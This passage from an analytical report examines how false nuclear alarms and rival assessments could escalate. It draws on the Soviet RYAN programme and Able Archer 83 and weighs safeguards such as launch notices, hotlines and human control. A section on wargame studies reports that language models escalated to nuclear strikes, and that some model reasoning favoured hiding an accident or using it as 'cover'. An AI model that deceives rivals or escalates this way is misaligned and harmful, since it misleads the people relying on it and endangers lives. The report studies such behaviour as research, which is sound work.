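### How the evidence grew

The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) divides the war scare into a largely hidden phase from 1981 and a more visible one from 1983. The hidden phase included the search for signs of an American strike. Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced this search to its officers in May 1981, and the KGB then sent detailed instructions to its offices abroad.

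Some of the indicators were sensible, such as NATO's procedures for consulting about nuclear weapons. Others were very indirect, such as the movement of money and gold on Wall Street, and of high-grade jewellery and rare paintings. The London office had orders to observe banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From February 1983, offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

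According to the Board, none of the London political officers who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They sent in reports anyway. In March 1984 the office sent Moscow a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Another report covered a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of indicators, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting.

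A blood drive is about as likely in peacetime as before a war, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. But if an assessor treats each such report as twice as likely before an attack as in peacetime, and treats ten of them as independent, their combined likelihood ratio is about 1,000. That would turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into roughly even odds. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the weights the KGB used. The actual reports were not independent, because Moscow had ordered officers to look for them.

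The London officers knew their evidence was weak but did not say so in their cables. KGB field reports customarily did not name specific sources, so staff in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from a secret document. Even trivial items from public sources entered the database.

### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer, its yearly exercise in nuclear release procedures, from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov dismissed the Soviet satellite false alarm. Soviet intelligence routinely monitored these exercises, but the 1983 exercise had new features. NATO tested new release procedures, and in messages before the exercise it moved its forces, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

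Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. They stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. They also moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and kept aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November Moscow ordered KGB offices in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack.

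The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. Some of these measures had previously appeared only in real crises, and Soviet commanders had ordered many of them in secret, which would have made little sense if they were propaganda. The Board thought the situation could have become extremely dangerous if coincidences or faulty intelligence had made the exercise look like a real attack. It also thought it fortunate that Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness in response, although he had no guidance on what the alert might mean. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, later wrote that he did not think the Soviets had been "crying wolf".

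Sceptics reply that putting selected air units on alert is far from preparing for nuclear war. American intelligence detected no large-scale mobilisation by the Warsaw Pact, and the pause in flying overlapped with a Soviet national holiday. Akhromeyev, then a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, later said he had never heard of Able Archer. The historian Simon Miles disputed in 2020 that the exercise nearly led to nuclear war, and several other scholars also doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack.

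Akhromeyev's statement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Board cites a report that he called war "imminent" in 1984, so he may have feared war but not remembered this particular exercise, or he may have known it by another name. The absence of mobilisation is more persuasive, although the Board doubted that American intelligence would have detected all the signs. American intelligence took two weeks after the exercise to learn the extent of the air alert.

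Both sides of the dispute can accept that Soviet commanders took precautions against a possible attack. These precautions do not show that the commanders believed an attack was probable, since one who thought the chance was 2 per cent might have done much the same as one who thought it was 60. The public evidence makes serious concern likely, but it contains no record of a Soviet decision to strike and little sign that leaders were close to making one. The strongest argument that the situation was dangerous concerns what might have happened if NATO had reacted differently.

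### The American estimates

In May 1984, the American intelligence agencies first jointly assessed whether the Soviets feared an attack, in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984). They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They thought Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad, and that each unusual military move had its own ordinary explanation.

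It was reasonable to suspect that Soviet expressions of fear were propaganda, because the Soviet Union was campaigning hard against new American missiles in Europe and fear of war helped that campaign. But propaganda can exaggerate a real fear, so the campaign was not strong evidence that the fear was fake.

The estimate also relied on the absence of a general Soviet alert. As the Board later noted, American intelligence had not seen such an alert since the Second World War, even during crises. If Soviet leaders would probably have avoided one even when frightened, for fear of provoking an attack, its absence was weak evidence that they were not frightened.

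The analysts conceded deep in the text that the Soviet worry might be genuine. They also wrote that they had inadequate information on the Soviet leaders' state of mind and could not yet examine in detail how Moscow had interpreted recent NATO exercises. They did not soften their main conclusion to reflect these doubts, so a hurried reader would have seen a confident judgment and missed the reasons to question it.

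In June, William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Reagan a memorandum from his warning staff that suggested the opposite of the joint estimate from May. The staff noted that the Soviets were making real sacrifices. For example, they had stopped lending military trucks for the harvest and had converted tractor factories to produce tanks. Reagan called the events "really scary". In August, a second joint estimate repeated the May conclusion in almost the same words.

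Later assessments disagreed. An estimate in December 1987 concluded that top Soviet leaders had generally not seen a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. Another, in 1988, accepted the reports about RYAN and attributed the programme to high-level political concern, but very few people were allowed to read it.

The Board concluded in February 1990 that the fear had probably been real and that the 1984 estimates were overconfident. It objected most to the analysts choosing one explanation and defending it. It wanted estimates to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the risk of wrongly rejecting it. As an illustration, suppose analysts had put the chance of genuine fear at only 20 per cent, but judged that wrongly dismissing it would be 100 times as harmful as wrongly accepting it. They should then have advised the president to act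 as though the fear might well be real. A well-designed automated assessor would also need to separate the probability of an explanation from the threshold for acting on it.

The Board acknowledged that some of its confidence came from information unavailable in 1984. It called its account a "plausible interpretation" and not the last word. In 1989, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which was responsible for the joint estimates, wrote that the failing "was not grave".

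### How close is the precedent?

RYAN is an imperfect example of two opposing automated assessors. Only the Soviet side used a computer model for this purpose, while analysts produced the American estimates. Even on the Soviet side, people chose the model's weights, assumed that weakness would invite attack, and decided how to respond to the score.

The two governments were also answering different questions. Soviet officials were estimating whether the United States would attack, while American analysts were estimating whether Soviet leaders expected an attack. The Americans were right that no attack was coming, but they probably misjudged what Soviet leaders feared. Software that estimates a rival's intentions could easily make the same error, because it would need to infer what the rival believes about the software's own government, and the rival keeps the evidence of those beliefs secret.

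A model of their own might not have helped the Americans. It would have lacked the same information about Soviet leaders and American provocations that the Americans themselves lacked, and it might have turned a doubtful judgement into a precise score. If both governments had used similar software, they might have agreed more often about whether a radar track was a missile. They would still have disagreed about intentions, because each would have entered its own secret information and starting estimate.

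There is no public case of two automated assessors contradicting each other, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. An outsider would need both sides' estimates for the same moment to recognise a contradiction, and governments rarely release even one. For example, the report that contains the RYAN score for 1984 stayed secret until October 2015.

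## When does one side's false alarm set off the other's?

A false alarm can spread when the country that receives it takes a precaution, such as dispersing its bombers, and a rival detects the movement. If the rival responds with a precaution of its own, the first country may take that as confirmation of the original alarm. No public record seems to show a false missile warning completing this cycle. In the known cases, the exchange stopped after one or two steps.

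The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the underlying fear in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot to avoid being shot because he thinks the other is about to fire. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The political scientist Paul Bracken applied a similar idea to military organisations in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). He argued that American and Soviet warning systems had become so sensitive, and so closely tied to their forces, that the two militaries behaved like one connected system. If one side went on alert, the other would detect it almost at once and take protective measures, even if nobody knew what the alert meant. The first side would then detect those measures.

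Bracken also described how separate events can seem to confirm each other. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders received reports of unidentified aircraft over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and Soviet warships on the move. Together, the reports looked like the start of a Soviet attack. But the aircraft over Turkey were a flock of swans, the other reports also had innocent explanations, and their timing was a coincidence rather than the result of a loop.

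### From a false alarm to its echo

Suppose country A's warning system reports missiles that do not exist. The loop would then have four more steps:

1. Before staff have explained the alarm, A takes a precaution it can reverse, such as sending bombers to other airfields or mobile launchers out of their garages.
2. Country B detects the movement. It knows nothing about A's false alarm, so preparation for an attack is a plausible explanation.
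3. B disperses its own launchers so that they would survive.
4. A detects B's dispersal and treats it as further evidence of an attack.

A's mistake in the last step is to treat an echo of its own precaution as independent evidence. Suppose the false alarm has already raised A's odds of an attack to 1 to 20. If A thinks a dispersal is 20 times likelier before an attack than at other times, the odds become even. But B might well have dispersed anyway after seeing A's bombers move. The right ratio could then be about 2, which gives odds of 1 to 10, or a 9 per cent chance of an attack. (These numbers are an illustration.)

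B's dispersal could also weaken the rule that two kinds of evidence must agree. If Bruce Blair was right that NORAD accepted strategic intelligence as one of its two indications, the dispersal might count as the second indication of an attack.

Explaining the false alarm may no longer end the exchange. A's engineers might find a faulty chip, but B's launchers really have moved in the past hour, which gives A a new reason to worry.

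### When does the exchange grow?

In the simplest model, each country responds with a fixed multiple, m, of the other's last precaution. If the first precaution has size 1, the response after n steps is

mⁿ

The tenth response is 11 per cent as large as the original precaution if m is 0.8, and about six times as large if m is 1.2. The two reactions may look alike at the start, because in either case the first response differs from the original precaution by only a fifth.

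When m is below 1, all the precautions add up to 1/(1 − m) times the first one. That is five times when m is 0.8, so even an exchange that dies away can involve a lot of military activity.

One restrained government can sometimes stop the loop even if its rival overreacts. If A responds with 1.5 times what it sees and B with 0.6 times, each round trip multiplies the alert by 0.9, and it slowly dies away. If A's multiple were 2, each round trip would multiply the alert by 1.2, and it would grow despite B's restraint, because the alert shrinks only when the product of the two multiples is below 1.

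Visibility affects the multiple most directly, because a country cannot respond to a precaution it doesn't detect. Missile crews can go on higher alert underground with little outward sign, but bombers taking off or submarines leaving port are easier to notice. Better surveillance would therefore lead a country to respond to more of its rival's precautions, though it might also show that those precautions were limited.

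When a response is automatic, no one can first decide that it isn't needed. In a small example from June 1980, an airborne command post took off after NORAD had dismissed the alarm.

Prior tension probably raises both countries' multiples at once. In calm periods, a bomber dispersal looks like an exercise, and a commander can wait a day to find out whether it is one. The same movement is more alarming in a crisis, when a commander who waits could lose any bombers or missiles that would not survive an attack.

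Speed matters mainly because a faster reaction from the other side is more likely to arrive before staff have explained the first alarm. With Barrett and colleagues' average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, the chance that it would still be unresolved is about 0.02 per cent if the reaction arrives after 30 minutes, and 24 per cent if it arrives after five. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars", in which AI-driven systems escalate a conflict very quickly.

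A fixed multiple is too simple in at least two ways. Small precautions may go unnoticed or seem too minor to answer, so small alarms should die out more easily than the model predicts. A country can also take only so many precautions. Once its bombers are in the air and its submarines are at sea, it can only wait or attack.

### What happened after real alerts?

The table gives the precautions in the best-documented cases, including two that did not begin with a false missile warning.

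| Event | Precautions | Known response from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East war, October 1973 | United States raised its worldwide alert level | Soviet leaders chose not to match it |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | American bomber crews boarded; interceptors and an airborne command post took off | Diplomatic complaint |
| Soviet training launch, March 1980 | Strategic Air Command changed its readiness; the president's airborne command post began to roll | None publicly known |
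| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Bomber crews started engines; one airborne command post took off | None publicly known |
| NATO exercise, November 1983 | Soviet air units went on alert | An American officer advised against raising readiness |

It is unclear whether the Soviet Union detected any of the precautions that followed the American false alarms. It complained about the November 1979 alarm, but it could have learned of that from American newspapers, which had already reported it. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 also lasted only minutes, which left the Soviet Union little time to notice aircraft starting their engines, discuss what this meant and respond.

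These cases therefore provide little evidence of how the Soviet Union would have responded to an alert it had clearly seen. The 1973 alert is better evidence, although a false alarm did not cause it.

On 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned Washington that he might send troops to the region without American agreement. Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert. That night American officials raised US forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels, mainly to deter him.

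Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, described the Soviet reaction in *Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (1995). By his account, the alert surprised the leaders and some wanted a military response, but Brezhnev preferred not to respond to it. The crisis eased the next day.

The 1973 alert shows that a government can see a rival's nuclear alert and decide not to match it. But Soviet leaders had hours to discuss the alert, and they could connect it to Brezhnev's own message. A rival would have no such explanation for an alert caused by a computer fault.

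The 1973 alert also produced a false alarm when mechanics accidentally set off an alarm they were repairing at an air base in Michigan. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft before the duty officer recalled them. A precaution can therefore create new errors on the side that takes it, even if the rival does nothing.

In November 1983 the loop went one step further than in the American false alarms, because the Soviet air alert was a response to a NATO exercise. Leonard Perroots advised against responding in turn, which in the model's terms helped keep the next multiple close to zero. But American intelligence learned the full extent of the alert only later, so slow detection may have helped as much as good judgement. A faster assessor might have given his superiors a more alarming picture while the exercise was still going on.

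The five cases suggest that the typical Cold War multiple was below 1, at least for alerts that ended quickly or had an obvious political cause, but they are too few to show that the loop is harmless.

### Games with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study, draws partly on a wargame with autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, so a setting chosen as a signal could also make the next response more automatic.

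RAND concluded that machines would probably understand human signals worse than people do, especially signals of de-escalation. This matters because the loop can end only if one side notices that the other has scaled back its response. But the study was exploratory and covered conventional conflict. It supports the idea that speed can cause unintended escalation, without showing how often that would happen or whether the escalation would spread to nuclear forces.

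### Language models as rival states

In more recent games, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival states. An early study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days. All five tended to escalate, with no predictable pattern.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of that study with one small model, Mistral-7B. They ran each set of instructions ten times and scored every action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score was 6.37 with the original instructions. When they asked the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, the average fell 57 per cent to 2.76 and the model stopped taking nuclear actions.

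A request of fewer than 50 words had an encouragingly large effect, which makes the original escalation look less like a fixed property of the model. But the request only slowed escalation, which still rose over the 14 days in every version.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested a situation closer to Schelling's problem. Two copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Four models each played 20 games under each set of conditions.

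| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Two players who could exchange messages | 42.5% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who knew the game had ten rounds | 100% |

In the two-player games of unknown length, almost all the wars began in the first round, before either player had done anything for the other to misread. Fear alone might explain this, and some of the models' written reasoning described striking first as a precaution. But the rules also ranked attacking a passive rival as the best outcome, whereas Schelling's householder and burglar both prefer peace. Some of these wars may therefore reflect the reward for aggression rather than the fear of being attacked.

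### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of models trying to judge each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither knew the other's choice until both had moved.

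The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers. The table shows how well the models predicted their rivals.

| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
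| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne's description of the models as generally accurate depends on an uneven scale. A military exercise scores 40 and a full-scale conventional assault 80, so a model that mistakes one for the other still counts as predicting within 50 points. A nuclear threat scores 350 and a limited nuclear strike 450, and Claude's average error is nearly as large as that gap.

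Gemini tended to predict more aggression than it met, which is the mistake that would keep a loop of false alarms going. Payne suggests that this may explain its aggressive responses. GPT-5.2 tended to predict less aggression than it met. The worst surprises came near deadlines, when a model that had been restrained for many turns suddenly escalated. Twice, Gemini's reasoning cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack.

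One scenario closely resembles the loop. Both players seem to have received its briefing that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours, so each began with a false attack assessment.

When Gemini played GPT-5.2 in this scenario, GPT-5.2 announced a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row. The warnings may have been meant to deter an attack, but in its reasoning, Gemini treated them as cover for GPT-5.2's final preparations to attack. It launched a strategic nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

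Claude began the same scenario against Gemini by returning its forces to their starting positions. Its reasoning noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the very war it was trying to prevent. Gemini then de-escalated. One pair of games proves little, but it fits the model's prediction that a single restrained response can change the course of an exchange. (Claude escalated later and won.)

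Payne also built in accidents. When a player took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three levels higher. Only the player affected knew this was an accident. Some models' reasoning treated admitting the accident as less useful than letting the rival think it was deliberate. In one case Claude's reasoning described an accident as possible "cover" for further nuclear moves.

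These accidents make the headline results hard to interpret. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accidents could only escalate and that they occurred 46 times. They caused two of the three strategic nuclear attacks, both by GPT-5.2, which had chosen less extreme actions. The critique treats the three attacks as ending three separate games, but Payne's notes suggest that two of them happened in the same game.

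King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also reports that 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear weapon use. According to the critique, however, even the most aggressive model took actions that severe in at most 11 per cent of its moves. Both figures can be right because games averaged about 16 turns, which gave an unlikely choice many chances to occur.

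In Payne's games, rivals de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. This doesn't establish a multiple above 1, because the other 75 per cent includes rivals who stayed at the same level. The scoring also gave territory to whichever player escalated further. Real countries gain no territory by dispersing their bombers, so the games probably exaggerate the reward for matching an alert.

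### When the multiple varies

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead of exchanges. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to thousands of variations of 151 scenarios. In escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these answers chose a threat.

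The models' inconsistency is the more useful result for understanding the loop. Jensen and colleagues gave each model the same prompt five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A model used to recommend responses would therefore not have a fixed multiple.

When responses vary, a few reassuring tests could easily miss the exchanges that escalate dangerously. Suppose, for illustration, that each response is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 times the last one. After ten steps, a typical exchange would shrink to about a quarter of its original size, but about one in 18 would grow to more than six times its original size.

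None of these games contains a real warning system. Players learn what their rival did from a reliable summary, so they never have to judge whether a radar track is real or check with a sensor site. The models have no forces to lose, and their training text includes much writing about Cold War escalation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since Payne's games. The results are useful warnings about how a language model might interpret a rival's alert, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that two real warning systems would set each other off.

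### Why the loop might stop early

Some features of nuclear forces are reasons for optimism. An alert does not have to escalate, because bombers can land and launchers can return to their garages. A country whose submarines would survive an attack also has little need to match a rival's precautions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that states confident they could retaliate are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation, and that leaders generally want to keep control over nuclear use.

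This argument is persuasive for the United States, which has many missile submarines, but weaker for a country with few warheads or vulnerable launchers. The same article warns that AI could help rivals track mobile launchers and submarines. Such tracking could raise the multiple by making a country's leaders feel they must respond quickly, even if their warning software had improved.

Leaders have discounted alarming information before, as Brezhnev did in 1973, but he was judging a single alert that he could explain. It would be harder to dismiss a report of a rival dispersing its forces if it came just after a missile warning, especially if software had combined the two into one high score.

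Better assessors could help by explaining the first alarm before anyone took a visible precaution. Faster software would not necessarily help. If it halved both the time needed to resolve an alarm and the time before the echo returned, the alarm would be just as likely to still be open when the echo arrived. For aircraft and ships, though, it seems right that software would speed up the checking more than the echo, because it cannot make bombers fly faster. Even then, staff may still have to wait for radar.

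An assessor could also stop the loop by taking its own country's actions into account. If its data showed that American bombers had dispersed an hour earlier, it could treat a Russian dispersal as a likely response and give it much less weight as evidence of an attack. The calculation is easy, but the data may be hard to get. American officials could not compare Soviet actions with American ones during the war scare of the early 1980s, and software without access to records of American actions would do no better.

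## What would reduce the risk, and at what cost?

Most safeguards against a mistaken nuclear launch either make attack assessments more reliable or give leaders more time to question them. A government can adopt some of these alone, but others need a rival's cooperation. Those are harder to arrange, but they can correct errors that neither country could find with its own data.

### Separate results for each kind of sensor

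A warning centre could show officers the satellite and radar detections separately, and treat any combined score as an extra. This guards against an error in the merging software that would affect both results at once. It also preserves officers' access to direct sensor feeds, which helped to expose a faulty chip in June 1980.

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) describes a fictional Space Force sergeant in 2028 who has always checked warnings against his sensor's raw output. A new machine-learning system removes his access to that output, and he has less than two minutes to report. American engineers are still building FORGE, the new ground system for warning data, so keeping the raw output visible should cost little.

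The larger drawback of requiring a second sensor is slower warnings and missed attacks, since that sensor may report too late or not at all. One compromise would let the combined score trigger reversible steps, such as waking the president, but require two separate results before anyone recommends a launch.

### Software that looks only for false alarms

Sankaran proposes training software on past false alarms to look for evidence that a new alert is also false. He wants it to offer another explanation when the sensors point to an attack, as Petrov did in 1983. Such a program could not raise an alarm itself, and it might give a frightened leader a reason to wait.

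A program that checks alarms for signs of error would sometimes make a launch more likely, even if it was built to encourage restraint. This is because finding no signs of error is evidence that the attack is real. As an illustration, suppose an alarm has an even chance of being true, and the program finds signs of error in 80 per cent of false alarms and, wrongly, in 5 per cent of real attacks. The chance of an attack falls to about 6 per cent if the program finds such signs and rises to about 83 per cent if it finds none.

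Sankaran seems to accept this, since he also wants the software to reassure leaders that the action they are approving is justified. That reassurance would be dangerous after a new kind of false alarm, which the program would be most likely to fail to recognize as false. The serious alarms on record are few and had different causes, and staff can already explain the many routine ones.

A checklist of specific tests seems safer than a general verdict. Software could check whether anyone is running a simulated attack, whether the sun is shining into a satellite's sensor, and whether outgoing messages match the sensor data. Officers would see which causes of a false alarm it had ruled out, and would be less likely to take "no fault found" to mean "attack confirmed". No government seems to have announced such a program, so there is no track record to judge it by.

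### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic search for ways nuclear systems could cause accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, led one for the United States in the early 1990s, and the Navy later added coded controls to its missile submarines. Those controls address unauthorised launch but not false alarms. A review of warning systems could usefully look for faults that satellite and radar processing share, because estimates of the risk depend heavily on these shared faults.

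The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI. It warns that older reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed and engineers can test them adequately. Both assumptions may be false for machine learning, and retraining a classifier could make last year's review out of date. Reviewers would also need access to highly classified systems and knowledge of both nuclear operations and AI, which few people have.

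Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes a proposed physical safeguard called data diodes, one-way links that would carry intelligence data to command centres while keeping launch systems isolated from analytical AI. These could stop a faulty program from sending commands to weapons, but a false assessment would still reach command centres because it would travel in the permitted direction.

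### The dispute over launch on warning

Giving up launch on warning would probably reduce the risk more than any other step a country could take alone. It would remove the deadline for working out whether an alarm is false, though it would not make false alarms rarer.

The case for keeping the policy starts with the missiles in silos. According to Falcone and colleagues, who want to replace it, the United States adopted the policy in 1979 because planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy those missiles and their command posts. They argue that this fear is out of date, citing simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of silo-based missiles survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis which found that after a Russian attack, the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before, because many Russian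 silos would be empty.

Defenders of the policy reply that simulations of a nuclear attack are hard to trust, and that an attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order retaliation. An enemy who knew the missiles would stay in their silos could also plan a first strike with more confidence. China's growing arsenal adds to this worry because American planners may have to consider two large opponents.

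A leader should launch only if the probability of a real attack is above F / (F + M), where F is now the harm of launching on a false alarm and M is the extra harm of waiting when the attack is real. If F were 100 times M, for example, the leader would need to be about 99 per cent sure. The disagreement is over M. Critics think it is small because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate, while defenders think it could include losing the ability to retaliate at all.

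The US government wrote in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy, that it kept the ability to launch under attack but did not rely on it, because its forces could withstand a first strike. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having this option creates a "premium on haste in a crisis", although its defenders can take the government's statement to mean that it is harmless. The objection is persuasive, because an option the government does not need is a poor reason to ask a president to decide in minutes.

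James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, has proposed a middle course called "decide under attack". The president could respond to a warning with a delayed order, which forces would carry out even if the president died or lost contact. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. This removes much of the pressure to act at once, but a false alarm could still lead to a launch if the cancellation did not arrive. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might make several warning systems show a false attack and then disrupt communications, but they think the delay and other communication channels would make this hard. In a safer version, the order would take effect only after sensors confirmed nuclear explosions, as Perimetr reportedly requires.

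Giving up launch on warning would be harder for other countries than for the United States. Russia relies heavily on land-based missiles and keeps few submarines at sea, and China may doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an American strike. Both would probably want to build more mobile launchers or submarines first, which would be expensive and take years. The United States therefore has the strongest case for giving it up.

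Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution calling for de-alerting, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). De-alerting means making weapons slower to fire, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. It enforces the delay physically, but if a government put its warheads back during a crisis, that visible precaution could alarm a rival.

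### Announcing launches

Advance notice is meant to prevent the error behind the Norwegian rocket alert, in which a harmless launch looked like an attack. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The two sides exchange the notices through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals.

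The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends launch notification to space rockets and to more than 140 countries. It is not legally binding, and China has not joined. However, China has a notification agreement with Russia and gave the United States some warning before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches is a separate treaty and did not expire with it. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending the launch notices, and no public report seems to show that either country has stopped. But New START also provided for inspections and regular data on each side's missiles, launchers and bombers. Without these, analysts have a weaker basis for judging whether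 a movement is unusual.

Launch notices have few drawbacks. An attacker could announce a test to disguise a strike, but announcing one missile bound for empty ocean would not disguise a hundred bound for cities. Getting notices to the right people may be the bigger problem, since Norway's 1995 notice reached the Russian Foreign Ministry but not the General Staff.

### Hotlines

A hotline lets a government explain a precaution before its rival guesses the reason. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct text link in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American carrier aircraft were flying to investigate an attack on an American ship, the USS Liberty. Without the message, the Soviets might have thought the aircraft were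 joining the war.

Other pairs of rivals have communicated less reliably after incidents. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to explain it publicly. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

Even when someone answers, a bare denial proves little. Messages are more useful if they contain something the other side can check. A government could say, for example, that its bombers took off because of a computer fault and would land within the hour. That would mean admitting that its warning system had failed, which is embarrassing and might reveal a weakness.

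### Shared warning data

Rivals could also look at the same sensor data. They have done this once, when American and Russian officers monitored data from American warning systems together at a temporary centre in Colorado Springs from late December 1999 until mid-January 2000. Both governments worried that computers unable to handle the new year's date might produce false warnings. No dangerous false alarm occurred. The two sides cooperated successfully, but this hardly tested how well sharing data would work in a crisis.

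In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow where both countries would share launch data from their satellites and radars. The centre never opened. Disputes over taxes and liability delayed it, and relations then worsened, partly over missile defence.

Shared data would help more if each side trusted it. Suppose, for illustration, that a country in a crisis puts the odds of an attack at 1 to 20, and then its rival's shared data shows no missiles. If an attacker could fake that data only one time in 1,000, the odds fall to 1 to 20,000. If an attacker could fake it half the time, the odds fall only to 1 to 40. Raw data from many sensors would be harder to fake than a finished report, but would reveal more about how well the sensors work.

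Rivals would find it easier to trust each other's data on launches by other countries, since neither would usually gain by hiding those launches. A joint centre might therefore be most useful when a third country's missile or a research rocket looks like an attack by the rival.

The table shows which causes of contradictory assessments each measure could reduce.

| Measure | Cause it reduces | What remains |
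|---|---|---|
| Launch notices | Only one side knows the launch schedule | Unannounced launches and movements of forces |
| Hotlines | One side sees a precaution but not the reason | Grounds to disbelieve the explanation |
| Shared warning data | The two sides have different evidence about a launch | Secret plans and different starting estimates |
| Giving up launch on warning | A low threshold for firing | Different estimates of how likely an attack is |
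| Human control of launch | None directly | All of the above |

None of these measures would give rivals the same starting estimate of how likely an attack is. Years of notices, inspections and conversations might bring the estimates closer, but no agreement can require it.

### What governments have promised

Governments endorse human control of the launch decision more readily than any other safeguard. It prevents a program from launching weapons because of its own error. The most important difference between the official texts is whether they also cover the information a leader uses to decide.

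| Text | Human role in launch | Human role in informing the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| American, British and French working paper, 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned |

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Later that year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in a paper at the UN, although Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI. The State Department included the same idea in a draft declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

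The American law is narrower. Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not require human action in attack assessment. The posture review's promise is broader, but a later administration can replace a review more easily than a law.

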